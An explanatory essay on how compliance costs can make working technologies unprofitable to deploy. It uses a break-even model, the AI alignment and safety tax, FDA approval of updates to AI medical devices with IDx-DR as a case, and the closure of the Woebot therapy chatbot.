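# The cost of tunability: when ethical and regulatory constraints make an effective technology impractical to deploy

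## The argument that a working technology can be too costly to make acceptable

The cost of tunability is the money, time or product quality given up to make a working technology meet requirements other than performance, such as fairness, safety, legality and openness to inspection. A model that scores loan applicants may predict defaults accurately and still have to pass tests for discrimination. A medical device may relieve a symptom, but its maker needs a regulator's permission to sell it, and sometimes needs permission again after changing it. Some technologies may never earn enough to cover the expense of meeting these requirements.

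The argument that working technologies disappear for this reason has five steps:

1. A technology works: it does its stated job.
2. Society requires more of it than working.
3. Meeting those requirements costs money, time or performance.
4. If that cost exceeds what the maker can earn, the maker drops the technology.
5. Therefore some technologies go unused although they work.

Step 2 covers more than legal requirements, since ethics boards, customers, newspapers and a company's own staff can all make demands that go beyond the law. The conclusion follows from the premises. The argument is less secure when someone uses it to explain why a particular product failed, because steps 1 and 4 then become factual claims about that product. Its maker has an interest in both being believed, since saying that the product worked and that the rules made it fail is more comfortable than most other explanations.

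### Compliance cost and the alignment tax

"Tunability" is not an established term in this sense. In machine learning it usually means how much a model improves when someone adjusts its hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training begins. Probst, Boulesteix and Bischl (2018), in *Tunability*, measured it as the difference in expected error between an algorithm's default settings and the best settings for a given dataset, and compared six common algorithms on 38 datasets. *To tune or not to tune?* (2021) applies much the same measure to 200 datasets and finds some algorithms far more tunable than others. Both works measure a gain in performance, while the five steps concern the cost of getting something other than performance. An algorithm that gains a great deal from better settings could still be very expensive to make fair.

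The nearest established idea in economics and public administration is compliance cost. Under this term, the OECD (2014) includes what businesses spend to comply with a regulation and what governments spend to administer and enforce it. The business costs are labor, overheads, equipment, materials, outside services and reporting paperwork. They do not include sales lost because a maker had to weaken its product.

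The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2025* (2025) covers a wider range of costs, including litigation, lost investment opportunities and reduced innovation. It classes unnecessary delay as a "hassle cost", a category so loosely defined that officials leave it out of most assessments. The official estimate of a rule's cost may therefore omit the items that matter most to a firm deciding whether to launch.

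The "alignment tax" in AI safety is a closer parallel. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes the tax as the extra money, developer time and computing that an aligned system needs compared with an unaligned one, plus any performance it loses. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. At one extreme, the tax is zero and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. At the other, which is the five-step argument taken to its limit, alignment destroys all the system's performance, leaving a choice between an unaligned system and none.

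Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides the burden of aligning a model into lost performance, development expense and time to deployment. Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, estimated that aligning InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, cost perhaps 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. The process took about nine months the first time and about three once the team could reuse its data and code. He was more concerned about lost performance, and thought even a 10 percent loss might be prohibitive where customers can switch suppliers easily.

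That last judgment depends on nobody enforcing a common standard, a condition Leike states. The alignment tax puts a company at a disadvantage because its competitors can avoid it. In a regulated market they have to pay it too, and a cost that every seller bears may just raise the price. Sellers in such a market would abandon a product only if they could not sell it profitably even with every rival bearing the same cost.

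### Six kinds of tuning cost

Leike's categories leave out costs from outside the laboratory, such as audits and lawsuits, and do not separate one-time costs from recurring ones. Owen Cotton-Barratt makes that second distinction in *Safety tax functions*. Some safety problems are "once-and-done". After engineers learn to build with fire-resistant materials, for example, they can apply the solution cheaply, even in much larger buildings. Others, like computer security, are ongoing because each advance opens new routes of attack. Most real problems are a bit of both. For a product on sale, the distinction determines whether the burden shrinks over time as the product succeeds or recurs every year.

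Six kinds of tuning cost cover the ground. The right-hand column gives figures for an invented product, a piece of regulated software.

| Tuning cost | What it covers | Symbol | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off proof | Evidence the maker must produce before selling, such as a clinical trial | F | $4 million |
| Yearly audit | Inspections and reports that recur even if the product never changes | R | $300,000 a year |
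| Cost per update | Testing, paperwork or fresh approval after a change | k, paid u times a year | $100,000, 4 times a year |
| Lost performance | Margin lost because the adjusted product does its job less well | d | $4 per user a year |
| Expected liability | The chance of a claim multiplied by its size, spread over all users | h | $2 per user a year |
| Delay | Selling time lost while the maker gathers evidence or waits for a decision | shortens T | 5 years left on sale |

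### The break-even condition

Let T be the number of years on sale, N the number of users, and m the yearly margin per user before any tuning cost. The product is worth launching if

T × [N × (m − d − h) − R − u × k] > F

The inner part of the formula is what each user brings in after subtracting lost performance and liability. Multiplying this by the number of users and subtracting the cost of the audit and updates gives the yearly surplus. The total surplus over the years on sale must exceed the upfront cost of the proof. Delay has no separate term because it shortens T, the number of years on sale. A patent expires, a rival catches up or the money runs out on roughly the same date even if the product launches late.

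Suppose the software has 50,000 users and earns a margin of $40 a year on each. Lost performance takes $4 of that and liability takes $2, leaving $34 per user, or $1.7 million a year. The annual audit costs $300,000 and the year's four updates cost $400,000, which leaves $1 million. Over five years the maker earns $5 million, more than the $4 million cost of the proof, so it launches.

If the maker updates the software monthly instead of quarterly, the twelve updates cost $1.2 million a year and the yearly surplus falls to $200,000. Over five years that adds up to $1 million against the same $4 million, so the maker drops the product, even though it is just as useful as it was with quarterly updates.

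The profitable version would make only $1 million over five years, because tuning takes $9 million of the $10 million the software would otherwise bring in. A one-year delay would eliminate that profit, as would a doubling of lost performance from $4 to $8 per user. A stricter accountant might already reject the product, because the $4 million is spent at the start and the income arrives later. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, five annual payments of $1 million are worth about $3.8 million on launch day.

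Market size matters more than any of this. The audit, the updates and the proof cost the same however many people use the software. Spread over 50,000 users and five years, they come to $30 per user per year, out of a $40 margin. With 500,000 users, they would come to $3. The argument is therefore strongest for products with small markets, because rules that barely affect a widely used product can make a smaller one impractical to deploy.

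The condition also separates the decision to launch from the decision to keep selling. Before launch, the maker considers whether the whole sum exceeds F. After launch, F is spent and can't be recovered, so the maker considers only whether the yearly surplus is positive. With twelve updates a year, the software would never launch, but a firm that had already paid for the proof would keep selling it because it would still have a surplus of $200,000 a year. The cost of past proof therefore can't explain why a firm withdraws a product already on the market. Either the yearly surplus must have become negative, or the firm must have found a better use for its people.

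Instead of dropping the product, the maker in the example could update it five times a year, make a $500,000 profit over its life, and leave users with older software. Regulators may encounter this outcome more often than abandonment, though it is much harder to notice.

### Tuning costs that fall

None of these variables is constant. Research on the "safety tax", a near-synonym for the alignment tax, measures one of them, lost performance, unusually cleanly. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took an open model already trained to reason step by step and trained it further to refuse harmful requests. Before this further training, the model gave harmful answers to 60.4 percent of test prompts and averaged 63.4 percent accuracy on three mathematics and science benchmarks. Training on examples with long written-out reasoning cut harmful answers to 30.8 percent and accuracy to 56.3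 percent. Training on flat refusals cut harmful answers to 0.8 percent, but accuracy fell to 32.5 percent. The underlying model had scored 40.8 percent before it learned to reason, so the model trained on refusals had lost all the accuracy that its reasoning training had added.

Later methods recovered much of the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes it largely to training examples that differ too much from the model's own writing style. Rewriting the flat-refusal examples in that style improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2 percent over training on the originals. In *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), each training step combines an adjustment for safety with one for reasoning, and where the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety adjustment that would damage reasoning. The paper reports better safety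 with general reasoning intact, on models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters.

These are benchmark scores, and nobody has converted them into lost sales. Even so, a maker who gave up in early 2025 because safety training ruined the product would have had much less reason to do so by late 2026. Tuning can even make a model more useful. Leike notes that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to untuned models of similar size because the untuned models were so awkward to use.

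A maker can also reduce costs by applying an expensive safeguard only where it matters. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculates that a safeguard that multiplies cost by 100 adds roughly 10 percent to the total if it is applied to 0.1 percent of a system's actions. The same reasoning would favor a rule that requires fresh approval only for risky updates, provided that someone can identify them in advance.

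Regulators can also replace the cost of proof before release with liability for harm afterward. The economist Joshua Gans finds that liability works better than restrictions before release in many scenarios. For the hypothetical software, the $4 million cost of proof is equivalent to an extra $16 of liability per user per year. Because liability grows with the number of users and the cost of proof does not, the change helps small products most. But relying on liability also means that people may get hurt before anyone learns whether the product is safe, and regulators usually demand proof first to prevent this.

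### Why "effective" needs proof

The discussion so far has taken step 1, that the technology works, for granted. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that critics and policymakers tend to assume, as salespeople do, that AI products work, and then move on to whether they are fair or explainable. From a database of more than 800 reported incidents, they selected 283, dating from 2012 to 2021, in which the harm came from a failure of the technology itself. Some systems were given impossible tasks, such as inferring criminality from a face. Others were badly engineered, broke down in conditions their designers had not foreseen, or did less than the seller claimed. Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud falsely flagged more than 20,000 people.

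These cases are not a reliable guide to current failure rates, because a collection of incidents cannot show how often products fail and today's systems are far more capable. The logical point still holds. "If a product works, we can weigh its costs and benefits," they write, and if it does not, there is nothing to weigh. So when regulation removes a useless product from the market, no good technology has been lost to the cost of tuning.

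The evidence therefore has to come from a trial or from field data, because a good demonstration is too weak and a published comparison often is too. Raji and colleagues cite a review of studies comparing diagnostic AI with clinicians, which found 10 randomized trials and 81 studies of other designs. In those 81, the median number of experts in the comparison group was four. They also describe a sepsis-prediction model sold by the health-records company Epic. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before outside researchers tested it and found that it generalized poorly to other hospitals.

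In medicine, the one-off proof that satisfies the regulator is often the same trial that establishes that the product works. Counting the trial's whole cost as a burden on a working technology assumes that the technology works before the trial has shown it. Some of F pays for finding out whether step 1 is true, and a careful maker would spend that part even if no regulator required it.

### Technologies that people chose not to pursue

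AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* is the closest thing to a systematic search for working technologies left unused. The group, which studies the future of AI, wanted to know when concerns about harm to other people can outweigh a large incentive to build something. It looks for cases where someone could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back because of downsides that would not have fallen directly on them.

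AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger investigated three cases of forgone technology. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the value forgone from geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the climate, at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. For nuclear power, the estimate is $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year in the countries that restricted it. The third case is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The estimate for COVID-19 is $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives, although the group's summary essay gives only "many thousands of lives".

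AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* identifies social norms backed by enforceable rules as the main obstacle. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of regulators would have lost its standing in medicine, which, according to the essay, would have hurt more than a fine. Scientists have particular influence early on. Geoengineering was close to taboo among climate researchers until the editor of a major journal broke the silence, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. The essay adds that regulators have a lopsided incentive, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good.

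Learning also affects the break-even condition, because technologies normally get cheaper as firms build more of them. When rules and public opposition slowed the construction of nuclear plants from about 1970, they also slowed the learning that would have made plants cheaper and safer. A high tuning cost can therefore persist by slowing the construction that would reduce it. According to the essay, safety oversight raised the cost of building American plants tenfold.

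The author admits to writing the essay with more confidence than the underlying beliefs deserve, and the three cases fit the five-step argument unevenly. Nuclear power fits well, but geoengineering fails at step 1 because nobody has shown it works at scale, partly because opponents blocked even small experiments. The essay's main doubt about its own argument is who could have captured all that value. Releasing vaccines two months earlier would have saved many lives but might not have earned Pfizer or Moderna much more. If nobody could have collected the trillions, giving them up took little restraint.

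### Rival explanations

That doubt is one of four rival explanations that have to be ruled out before a technology's abandonment can be attributed to the cost of making it acceptable. The others are weak demand, poor performance and a bad fit with the work users actually do.

Weak demand means N is small. Having no one to pay means m is small, typically because the buyer is not the person who benefits, as when insurers will not cover a treatment that patients like. Poor performance undermines step 1 and usually reduces sales as well. IBM's Watson is the standard example. According to Raji and colleagues, the MD Anderson cancer center cancelled its contracts after spending $62 million without results. Bad fit is the subtlest of the four. A tool may work in a trial and still go unused because it adds steps to a nurse's shift, or because it requires the presence of the specialist whose time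 it was supposed to save.

A rough test is to remove every tuning cost and ask whether the product would have survived. The break-even condition omits ordinary overheads such as payroll and marketing, and a product whose margins could not have covered those would have failed under any rules. If the maker also closed the product in countries with lighter rules, or if competitors under the same rules kept operating, the constraint probably did not cause the closure.

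Sometimes the test doesn't identify a single cause, because the causes compound each other. The hypothetical software breaks even at about 44,000 users. With 40,000 it fails, though it would have survived with either 10,000 more customers or a cheaper audit and fewer approvals. Its maker would blame the regulator, the regulator would blame low sales, and both would be right. It is then more useful to ask whether the regulatory burden or the sales were further from what anyone could reasonably have expected.

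Even a clear answer would not by itself show whether stopping was a sensible decision or the result of a market or regulatory failure, because the condition counts only what the maker earns and pays. It leaves out externalities, the costs and benefits that fall on everyone else.

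## Medical software that must be approved again when it changes

The cost per update, k in the break-even condition, matters most when regulators approve one fixed version of a product that its maker could improve at any time. Medical software in the United States is the clearest example. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a program as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, with exceptions such as electronic patient records and wellness apps. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged while people use it. This approach suits a hip implant better than a program that finds tumors in scans, because the program may improve whenever its maker collects more scans, but the maker may need the FDA's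 permission for each update.

### Three routes to market

The route to market depends mainly on a device's risk. Most AI devices carry moderate risk, and their makers file a premarket notification, known as a 510(k). The maker must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new questions of safety or effectiveness. The maker does not have to prove from scratch that the device benefits patients.

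A novel device of low or moderate risk has no predicate, so its maker files a De Novo request. If the FDA grants the request, makers of later devices can use that device as their predicate. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

The fees below come from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* and apply from October 2026 through September 2027. The review goals for the 510(k) and De Novo routes come from *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), which the consultancy IntuitionLabs compiled from FDA data and trade analyses. The review goal for premarket approval comes from rapath's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA VI)*.

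| Route | Devices | Standard fee | Small-business fee | Review goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Similar to one already on sale | $28,653 | $7,163 | 90 days |
| De Novo | Novel, low or moderate risk | $191,020 | $47,755 | 150 days |
| Premarket approval | High risk | $636,732 | $159,183 | 180 days |

The FDA counts only its own review days toward these goals, so a company usually waits longer. For AI devices cleared in 2025, the median time from submission to clearance was 142 days, according to IntuitionLabs. The fees may soon fall, since the FDA plans to lower them in the next agreement, which starts in October 2027.

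The maker of the invented software in the previous section spends $100,000 on each update, and the 510(k) fee would account for a little over a quarter of that. The wait is probably a heavier burden than the fee. A company that submitted a 510(k) for every monthly update would have four or five applications pending at any time, each for a version its engineers had already replaced.

### When a change needs a new submission

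Only some changes require a new submission to the FDA. The maker of a device cleared through a 510(k) must file again if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change to the intended use. The rule is stricter for devices with premarket approval, where any change that affects safety or effectiveness requires a supplement, with some exceptions. The company records other changes in its own files. Supplement fees run from $44,571 for a minor change to $509,386 for the largest.

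The manufacturer makes the first judgment about whether a change needs new approval. Correcting a label on a screen clearly doesn't require it. Retraining a model so that it flags different patients usually does, because the test is whether the change could affect safety or effectiveness, even for the better.

These rules suit a locked algorithm, which gives the same output for the same input until somebody replaces it. An adaptive algorithm changes its own behavior as it learns from the data it processes, without anyone approving each change. Most real products fall between the two, because their makers retrain them by hand from time to time. If a program adapts to each hospital's patients, then after a year a hundred hospitals are using a hundred different versions, and the evidence behind the original authorization describes none of them exactly. Under the ordinary rules, the safe course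 is to lock the algorithm and improve it in occasional large steps.

### The change plan

In April 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper proposing a way around this. A company would describe its future changes in the original application, in what the agency called a predetermined change control plan, and the agency would authorize them with the device. Congress put the idea into law on December 29, 2022. Since then, a maker has not needed a new 510(k) or supplement for a change that follows an authorized plan.

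The FDA published draft advice on writing these plans for AI devices in April 2023 and a final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. A revision issued on August 18, 2025 keeps the plan's three parts and applies them to all three routes to market. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) write in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a note for their law firm's clients, that the revision also covers labeling and quality-system duties and includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission. The guidance is not legally binding, but the statute is.

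As a hypothetical example of how a plan works, suppose a company sells a program that analyzes chest X-rays for collapsed lungs. The program scores each X-ray from 0 to 100 and alerts a radiologist when the score reaches a threshold of 60. Out of 10,000 X-rays, 200 show a collapsed lung. The program catches 170 of them, a sensitivity of 85 percent. It also raises 980 false alarms among the other 9,800, so its specificity, the share of unaffected patients it correctly does not flag, is 90 percent.

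Radiologists tell the company they would accept more false alarms to miss fewer patients. At a threshold of 50, the program would catch 184 collapsed lungs, 14 more than before, and raise 1,470 false alarms, 490 more than before. That is 35 more false alarms for each extra patient found. The engineers need to change only one number, but without a plan they would need a new 510(k), because the change clearly affects how well the device works.

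**Planned changes.** The first part of the plan, the Description of Modifications, lists each change and the reason for it. It also covers how often the change happens, whether software or a person makes it, and whether it applies to every customer or only some. The FDA recommends a short list of specific changes that the maker can test. Here the company writes that it may lower the threshold from 60 to as low as 45, by hand, at most once a year, and for all hospitals at once.

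The second part, the Modification Protocol, covers the data, any retraining, the performance tests and the release of the update. The company commits to testing each new threshold on 10,000 fresh X-rays from hospitals that did not supply its development data. It also sets pass marks in advance, which require the 95 percent confidence interval (the range in which the true value plausibly lies) to be entirely above 85 percent for sensitivity and 84 percent for specificity.

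Suppose the fresh X-rays give the same results at a threshold of 50. The software catches 184 of 200 collapsed lungs, which gives an interval for sensitivity of about 87 to 95 percent. The interval for specificity starts just above 84 percent, and with both results the change passes. If the test set had contained only 50 collapsed lungs, the same 92 percent sensitivity would have given an interval starting at about 81 percent, and the change would have failed. When a change fails for reasons the company cannot resolve, it must record the failure and leave the device as it was.

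The FDA also wants each new version compared with both the original device and the version before it. Without the comparison to the original, a device could lose one point of sensitivity per update, pass every test, and be clearly worse after five updates. Similarly, the statute requires a competitor that uses the device as its predicate to compare its own product with the version from before any changes under the plan.

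In the third part, the impact assessment, the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change, separately and in combination, and explains how the protocol deals with the risks. The obvious risk is that radiologists who get 50 percent more false alarms start to ignore the alerts, which tests on stored X-rays cannot detect. The FDA asks applicants whether such tests are enough or whether users need to interact with the changed device, so this company might have to run a small study with radiologists.

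For each change, the plan saves the company the $28,653 fee and a median wait of 142 days. The company still has to do the testing and keep on file the evidence it would otherwise have submitted. The plan also makes the first application longer and harder to agree on. If the company and the FDA cannot agree on the plan, the company may have to withdraw it to get the device authorized. In terms of the break-even condition, a plan moves part of the cost of each update into the one-off proof, which helps a company that updates often but hardly helps one that updates every five years.

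### What a plan cannot cover

By law, a plan cannot change what a device is for, so the X-ray company could not use one to start detecting pneumonia. The FDA also thinks it can rarely judge in advance a change to a device's indications for use, meaning the conditions and patients for which it is authorized. It allows some exceptions, such as use with an additional component.

In one of the guidance's hypothetical examples, a company that sells software for analyzing photographs of skin lesions could use a plan to extend the software to new smartphones, as long as their cameras met a specification fixed in advance. It would need a new submission to use images from a heat-sensing camera or to sell a version directly to patients.

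Another example is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer retrains the model as planned and finds that it can now predict instability before it begins. This may be the company's most valuable improvement, but it needs a new submission because the plan did not specify how to test predictions. Retraining can produce improvements that engineers did not foresee and so could not include in the plan.

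A company that makes a change listed in its plan but tests it by a method other than the one the plan specifies will probably need a new submission, and changing the plan itself generally requires one too. Selling a device that deviates from its plan generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" under federal law, and the FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction.

The FDA will consider plans for software that keeps learning and installs its own updates, but it advises companies to limit how far the device may change and to talk to the agency before applying.

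### IDx-DR, a system that met the requirements

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Early treatment works well, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes checked as often as doctors recommend. IDx-DR is a program that analyzes photographs of the retina in an ordinary doctor's office and determines, without an eye specialist, whether the patient needs to see one.

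*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial funded by IDx, the program's maker. From January to July 2017, the researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at 10 primary care sites. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images and scans of the same eyes, and a specialist reading center at the University of Wisconsin graded them without knowing the program's output. A contractor locked the software before the trial and kept the company from accessing the software or the results until the data were final.

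Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease. The program caught 173 of them and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. After adjustment for the trial's recruitment of high-risk patients, sensitivity was 87.2 percent and specificity 90.7 percent, above the targets of 85 and 82.5 percent. The formal test was easier to pass than those targets suggest, because it required only ruling out sensitivity below 75 percent and specificity below 77.5 percent. The confidence interval for sensitivity extended down to 81.8 percent, which is below the target. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists examining eyes directly had caught between 33 and 73 percent of cases.

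Almost the same system had reached 97 percent sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. The ten-point drop is a fair measure of the gap between doing well in a demonstration and being effective. The trial measured accuracy, not whether patients kept their sight, but the evidence is still much stronger than for most AI devices. A review of 691 of them, cited by IntuitionLabs, found that 1.6 percent had data from a randomized trial and fewer than 1 percent reported any effect on patients' health.

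The company filed a De Novo request on January 12, 2018, and the FDA granted it 89 days later, on April 11. The agency's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, includes a protocol for deciding which later changes to the algorithm would need a 510(k). The protocol was a forerunner of the change plan, but it did not approve any changes in advance.

The company used the 510(k) route at least twice, with clearances in June 2021 and June 2022. For the 2022 version, engineers replaced the component that judges whether a photograph is good enough to analyze. The application was dated September 21, 2021, and clearance came almost nine months later. According to the FDA file copied in Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, the company tested the new version on stored data from 850 participants in the 2017 trial, which was far cheaper than recruiting new ones. Sensitivity rose from 87.4 to 87.7 percent and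 specificity from 89.5 to 90.1, while the share of patients who got a usable result fell from 96.4 to 95.2 percent. But the more often a company tests on the same patients, the more its software may fit only those patients, and the FDA asks applicants how they will prevent this.

Changing the camera required much more work. The FDA had authorized the program for use with one tabletop model, and some poorer clinics could not afford the equipment or spare the space. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues adapted the program to a cheaper handheld camera that photographs less of the retina, and ran a new trial with 626 people at eight sites (*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, 2024). Sensitivity per patient was 81.5 percent, compared with 87.2 percent in the original trial.

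They argue that the loss is worth accepting. Dividing 87.2 by 81.5 gives 1.07, so the cheaper version will find more disease overall if it reaches at least 7 percent more patients. They do not account for patients who would have received the more accurate test anyway. In the new trial, the program missed 14 of 60 eyes with sight-threatening disease, but expert graders looking at the same photographs missed those 14 and nine others.

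By 2024 clinics had adopted "many hundreds" of the original version of the system, now sold as LumineticsCore, according to Abràmoff and colleagues, several of whom have ties to the company, and insurance claims showed that its use was growing faster than that of any other medical AI. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports the manufacturer's figure of more than 1,000 clinics and notes that the company accepts liability for the program's decisions by contract, which is rare. The FDA cleared a competing system, EyeArt, in 2020, and *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three more trials of another competitor, with over 1,200 patients in total. Companies would be unlikely to keep entering this market if the cost of proof were prohibitive.

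Payment helps explain why. Abràmoff and colleagues credit the system's growth partly to "sustainable reimbursement", meaning that insurers reliably pay for the test. By mid-2024, the federal agency that runs Medicare had assigned payment for only about ten of the some 950 AI devices that the FDA had listed. Hospitals can buy other tools from their own budgets, but a screening test in a primary care office needs someone to pay for each use. Without that payment, IDx-DR might well have gone unused despite its trial results and approval, and it would have been wrong to blame regulation.

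### How many devices, and how many plans

The FDA's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its September 4, 2026 update, the latest authorized on June 29. The agency authorized 42 in the two decades to 2015, 235 in 2024 and 335 in 2025. About 97 percent of those authorized by late 2023 came through the 510(k) route. The list is incomplete because the FDA compiles it by searching public summaries for AI terms. It may also include fewer than 1,614 distinct products, since a new version of an old product can receive its own clearance.

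Change plans are still uncommon. According to a count cited by IntuitionLabs, 30 of the 295 AI devices cleared in 2025 had one, or about 10 percent. That is a reasonable start for a mechanism whose final guidance appeared only in December 2024, when many of the applications were probably well under way. But the low share may also mean that companies find the plans too hard to write or don't want to retrain their products often.

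Nobody seems to have published a good count of how often authorized devices change. Companies record minor changes only in their own files, and changes made under a plan require no new application. Without a count, it is hard to test the claim that approval slows improvement, which requires comparing the devices' update rate with that of similar software outside medicine.

### Slower improvement or unnoticed harm

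The argument against repeated approval is that it delays improvements. Clinics used IDx-DR's older image checker for the nine months that the new one spent in the application process. A company facing that wait will bundle small improvements into one large release or skip them, as the invented software's maker did when it cut its updates from twelve a year to five. The growth in authorizations doesn't rebut this argument, because it shows that companies can afford to enter the market, but not how much their products improve afterward or how many companies never applied.

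Users often cannot tell when an update has made a device worse. In the X-ray example, suppose the engineers raise the threshold from 60 to 70. Radiologists would see fewer false alarms and might well prefer the new version. They would not notice the extra collapsed lungs it missed until the patients came back sicker, if at all, and then few people would blame a software update. Customer feedback, which corrects most software, would make this product worse. Retraining can also hide a loss by raising average accuracy while lowering it for one group of patients.

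Both arguments assume that a device changes only when its maker changes it. A locked program can also get worse if hospitals buy new scanners or start treating different patients, a problem known as drift. Reviewing updates doesn't protect against drift, and it delays repairs. The remedy is to monitor devices in use, and the American system is weaker at this. The FDA's guidance only suggests that applicants consider whether they have a monitoring plan and criteria for returning to an earlier version. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency asked for public comment in September 2025 on how to measure devices' real-world performance, and Congress has since told it to report whether it needs new legal powers to oversee them after deployment.

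Stronger monitoring would make it safer to review fewer updates in advance, and a change plan already trades some advance review for monitoring. This trade helps least when few patients have the condition. A company with only 50 confirmed cases of collapsed lung to test on could not tell whether its new threshold met the standard, even if FDA review were free and immediate.

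## Woebot, a therapy chatbot closed before it was authorized

Woebot was a chatbot that led people through short exercises for low mood and anxiety. Its maker, Woebot Health, shut it down on June 30, 2025, after eight years, and the company's founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost of satisfying the FDA. Woebot Health had a small trial, a special status from the FDA and ample funding from investors, but it never won authorization, whereas the maker of IDx-DR had paid for a large trial, won authorization and found insurers willing to pay for the test. Darcy was making the five-step argument about her own product, so the rival explanations need checking too.

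### How Woebot worked

Cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) teaches people to notice distorted thoughts, test them against the evidence and change the habits that go with them. CBT suits software better than most therapies do because much of it is structured lessons and exercises. Woebot delivered these in daily chats of up to ten minutes. The bot asked users what was going on and how they felt, then offered a short video or a word game about a common distortion. Once a week it sent them a chart of their mood.

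*Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) describes Woebot as following a decision tree, a branching script that people write in advance, rather than composing its own sentences. Users mostly picked from suggested replies. They could also type freely, and at certain points language-processing software used what they typed to choose the next branch. If a student typed that one failed quiz meant she would fail the whole course, the software might send her to a lesson on overgeneralizing, with the same wording for every student on that branch. The introductory messages compared the bot to a "choose your own adventure self-help book" and told users to call 911 in an emergency.

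A script has a regulatory advantage because a reviewer can read all of it. A generative chatbot uses a large language model to compose each reply, so it can produce sentences that nobody has checked. But a script fails when a user writes something its writers did not expect. This was the most common complaint in the trial, made by 10 of the students who used the bot.

Later versions of Woebot also drew on interpersonal therapy and dialectical behavior therapy. They still used only "some" language processing, according to *Demographic and clinical characteristics associated with anxiety and depressive symptom outcomes*, a study of one of these versions.

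### The 2017 trial

In early 2017 Fitzpatrick and colleagues recruited 70 people aged 18 to 28 through a university community's social media site. All said they had symptoms of depression or anxiety. The researchers randomly assigned 34 to use Woebot for two weeks and directed the other 36 to a free government e-book on depression in college students. Both groups filled in the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that scores depression from 0 to 27, before and after the two weeks.

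The average score in the Woebot group fell from 14.3 to 11.1, while the e-book group's hardly changed, going from 13.3 to 13.7. The effect size, which is the difference between the groups divided by the spread of scores, was 0.44. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 2 percent of the time if the bot did nothing. Woebot made no difference to anxiety, which fell in both groups among students who finished the study. Students given the bot checked in 12 times on average over the two weeks.

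The trial has serious limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. It lasted only two weeks, nobody checked whether the gains persisted, and the participants knew which group they were in when they rated their own moods. The e-book group lost 31 percent of its members and the Woebot group 9 percent, so the researchers had to estimate many of the missing scores. The e-book contained no CBT, so the trial could not show whether the conversation helped or whether any CBT lesson would have done as well. Darcy was one of the paper's three authors, although Stanford collected the symptom data. The gain was also modest, since clinicians often look for a five-point change in a patient before calling it meaningful.

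In a later trial, four weeks of Woebot were no worse than a clinician-led CBT group at reducing depression, according to *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a 2025 review. The review also notes that the trial reported no effect size or significance test. Woebot probably helped people a little in the short run. The evidence for it is stronger than for most wellness apps but much weaker than for IDx-DR, and an insurer would reasonably have asked for more before deciding whether to pay.

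### From breakthrough status to closure

Woebot Health set out to get that evidence for postpartum depression. In 2021 the FDA gave its breakthrough designation to WB001, the company's planned eight-week prescription program for the condition (HLTH, *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App*, 2025). The designation gives a maker closer contact with the FDA and a faster review, but the maker still has to prove that the product works. That summer the company raised $90 million from investors.

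WB001 never reached the market. The company's other products carried a disclaimer that the FDA had not evaluated, cleared or approved them (reproduced in DiMe's *Woebot Case Study*). In April 2025 the company emailed users that the app would close at the end of June.

In Aguilar (2025), *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, published by the health news site STAT, Darcy attributes the closure to the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorization. This was a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI, which was harder still because the FDA had not explained how developers should test products built on language models. In STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025), Darcy also argues that AI is moving faster than the FDA can regulate it. Nine people stayed on to build something that would not need the FDA's permission.

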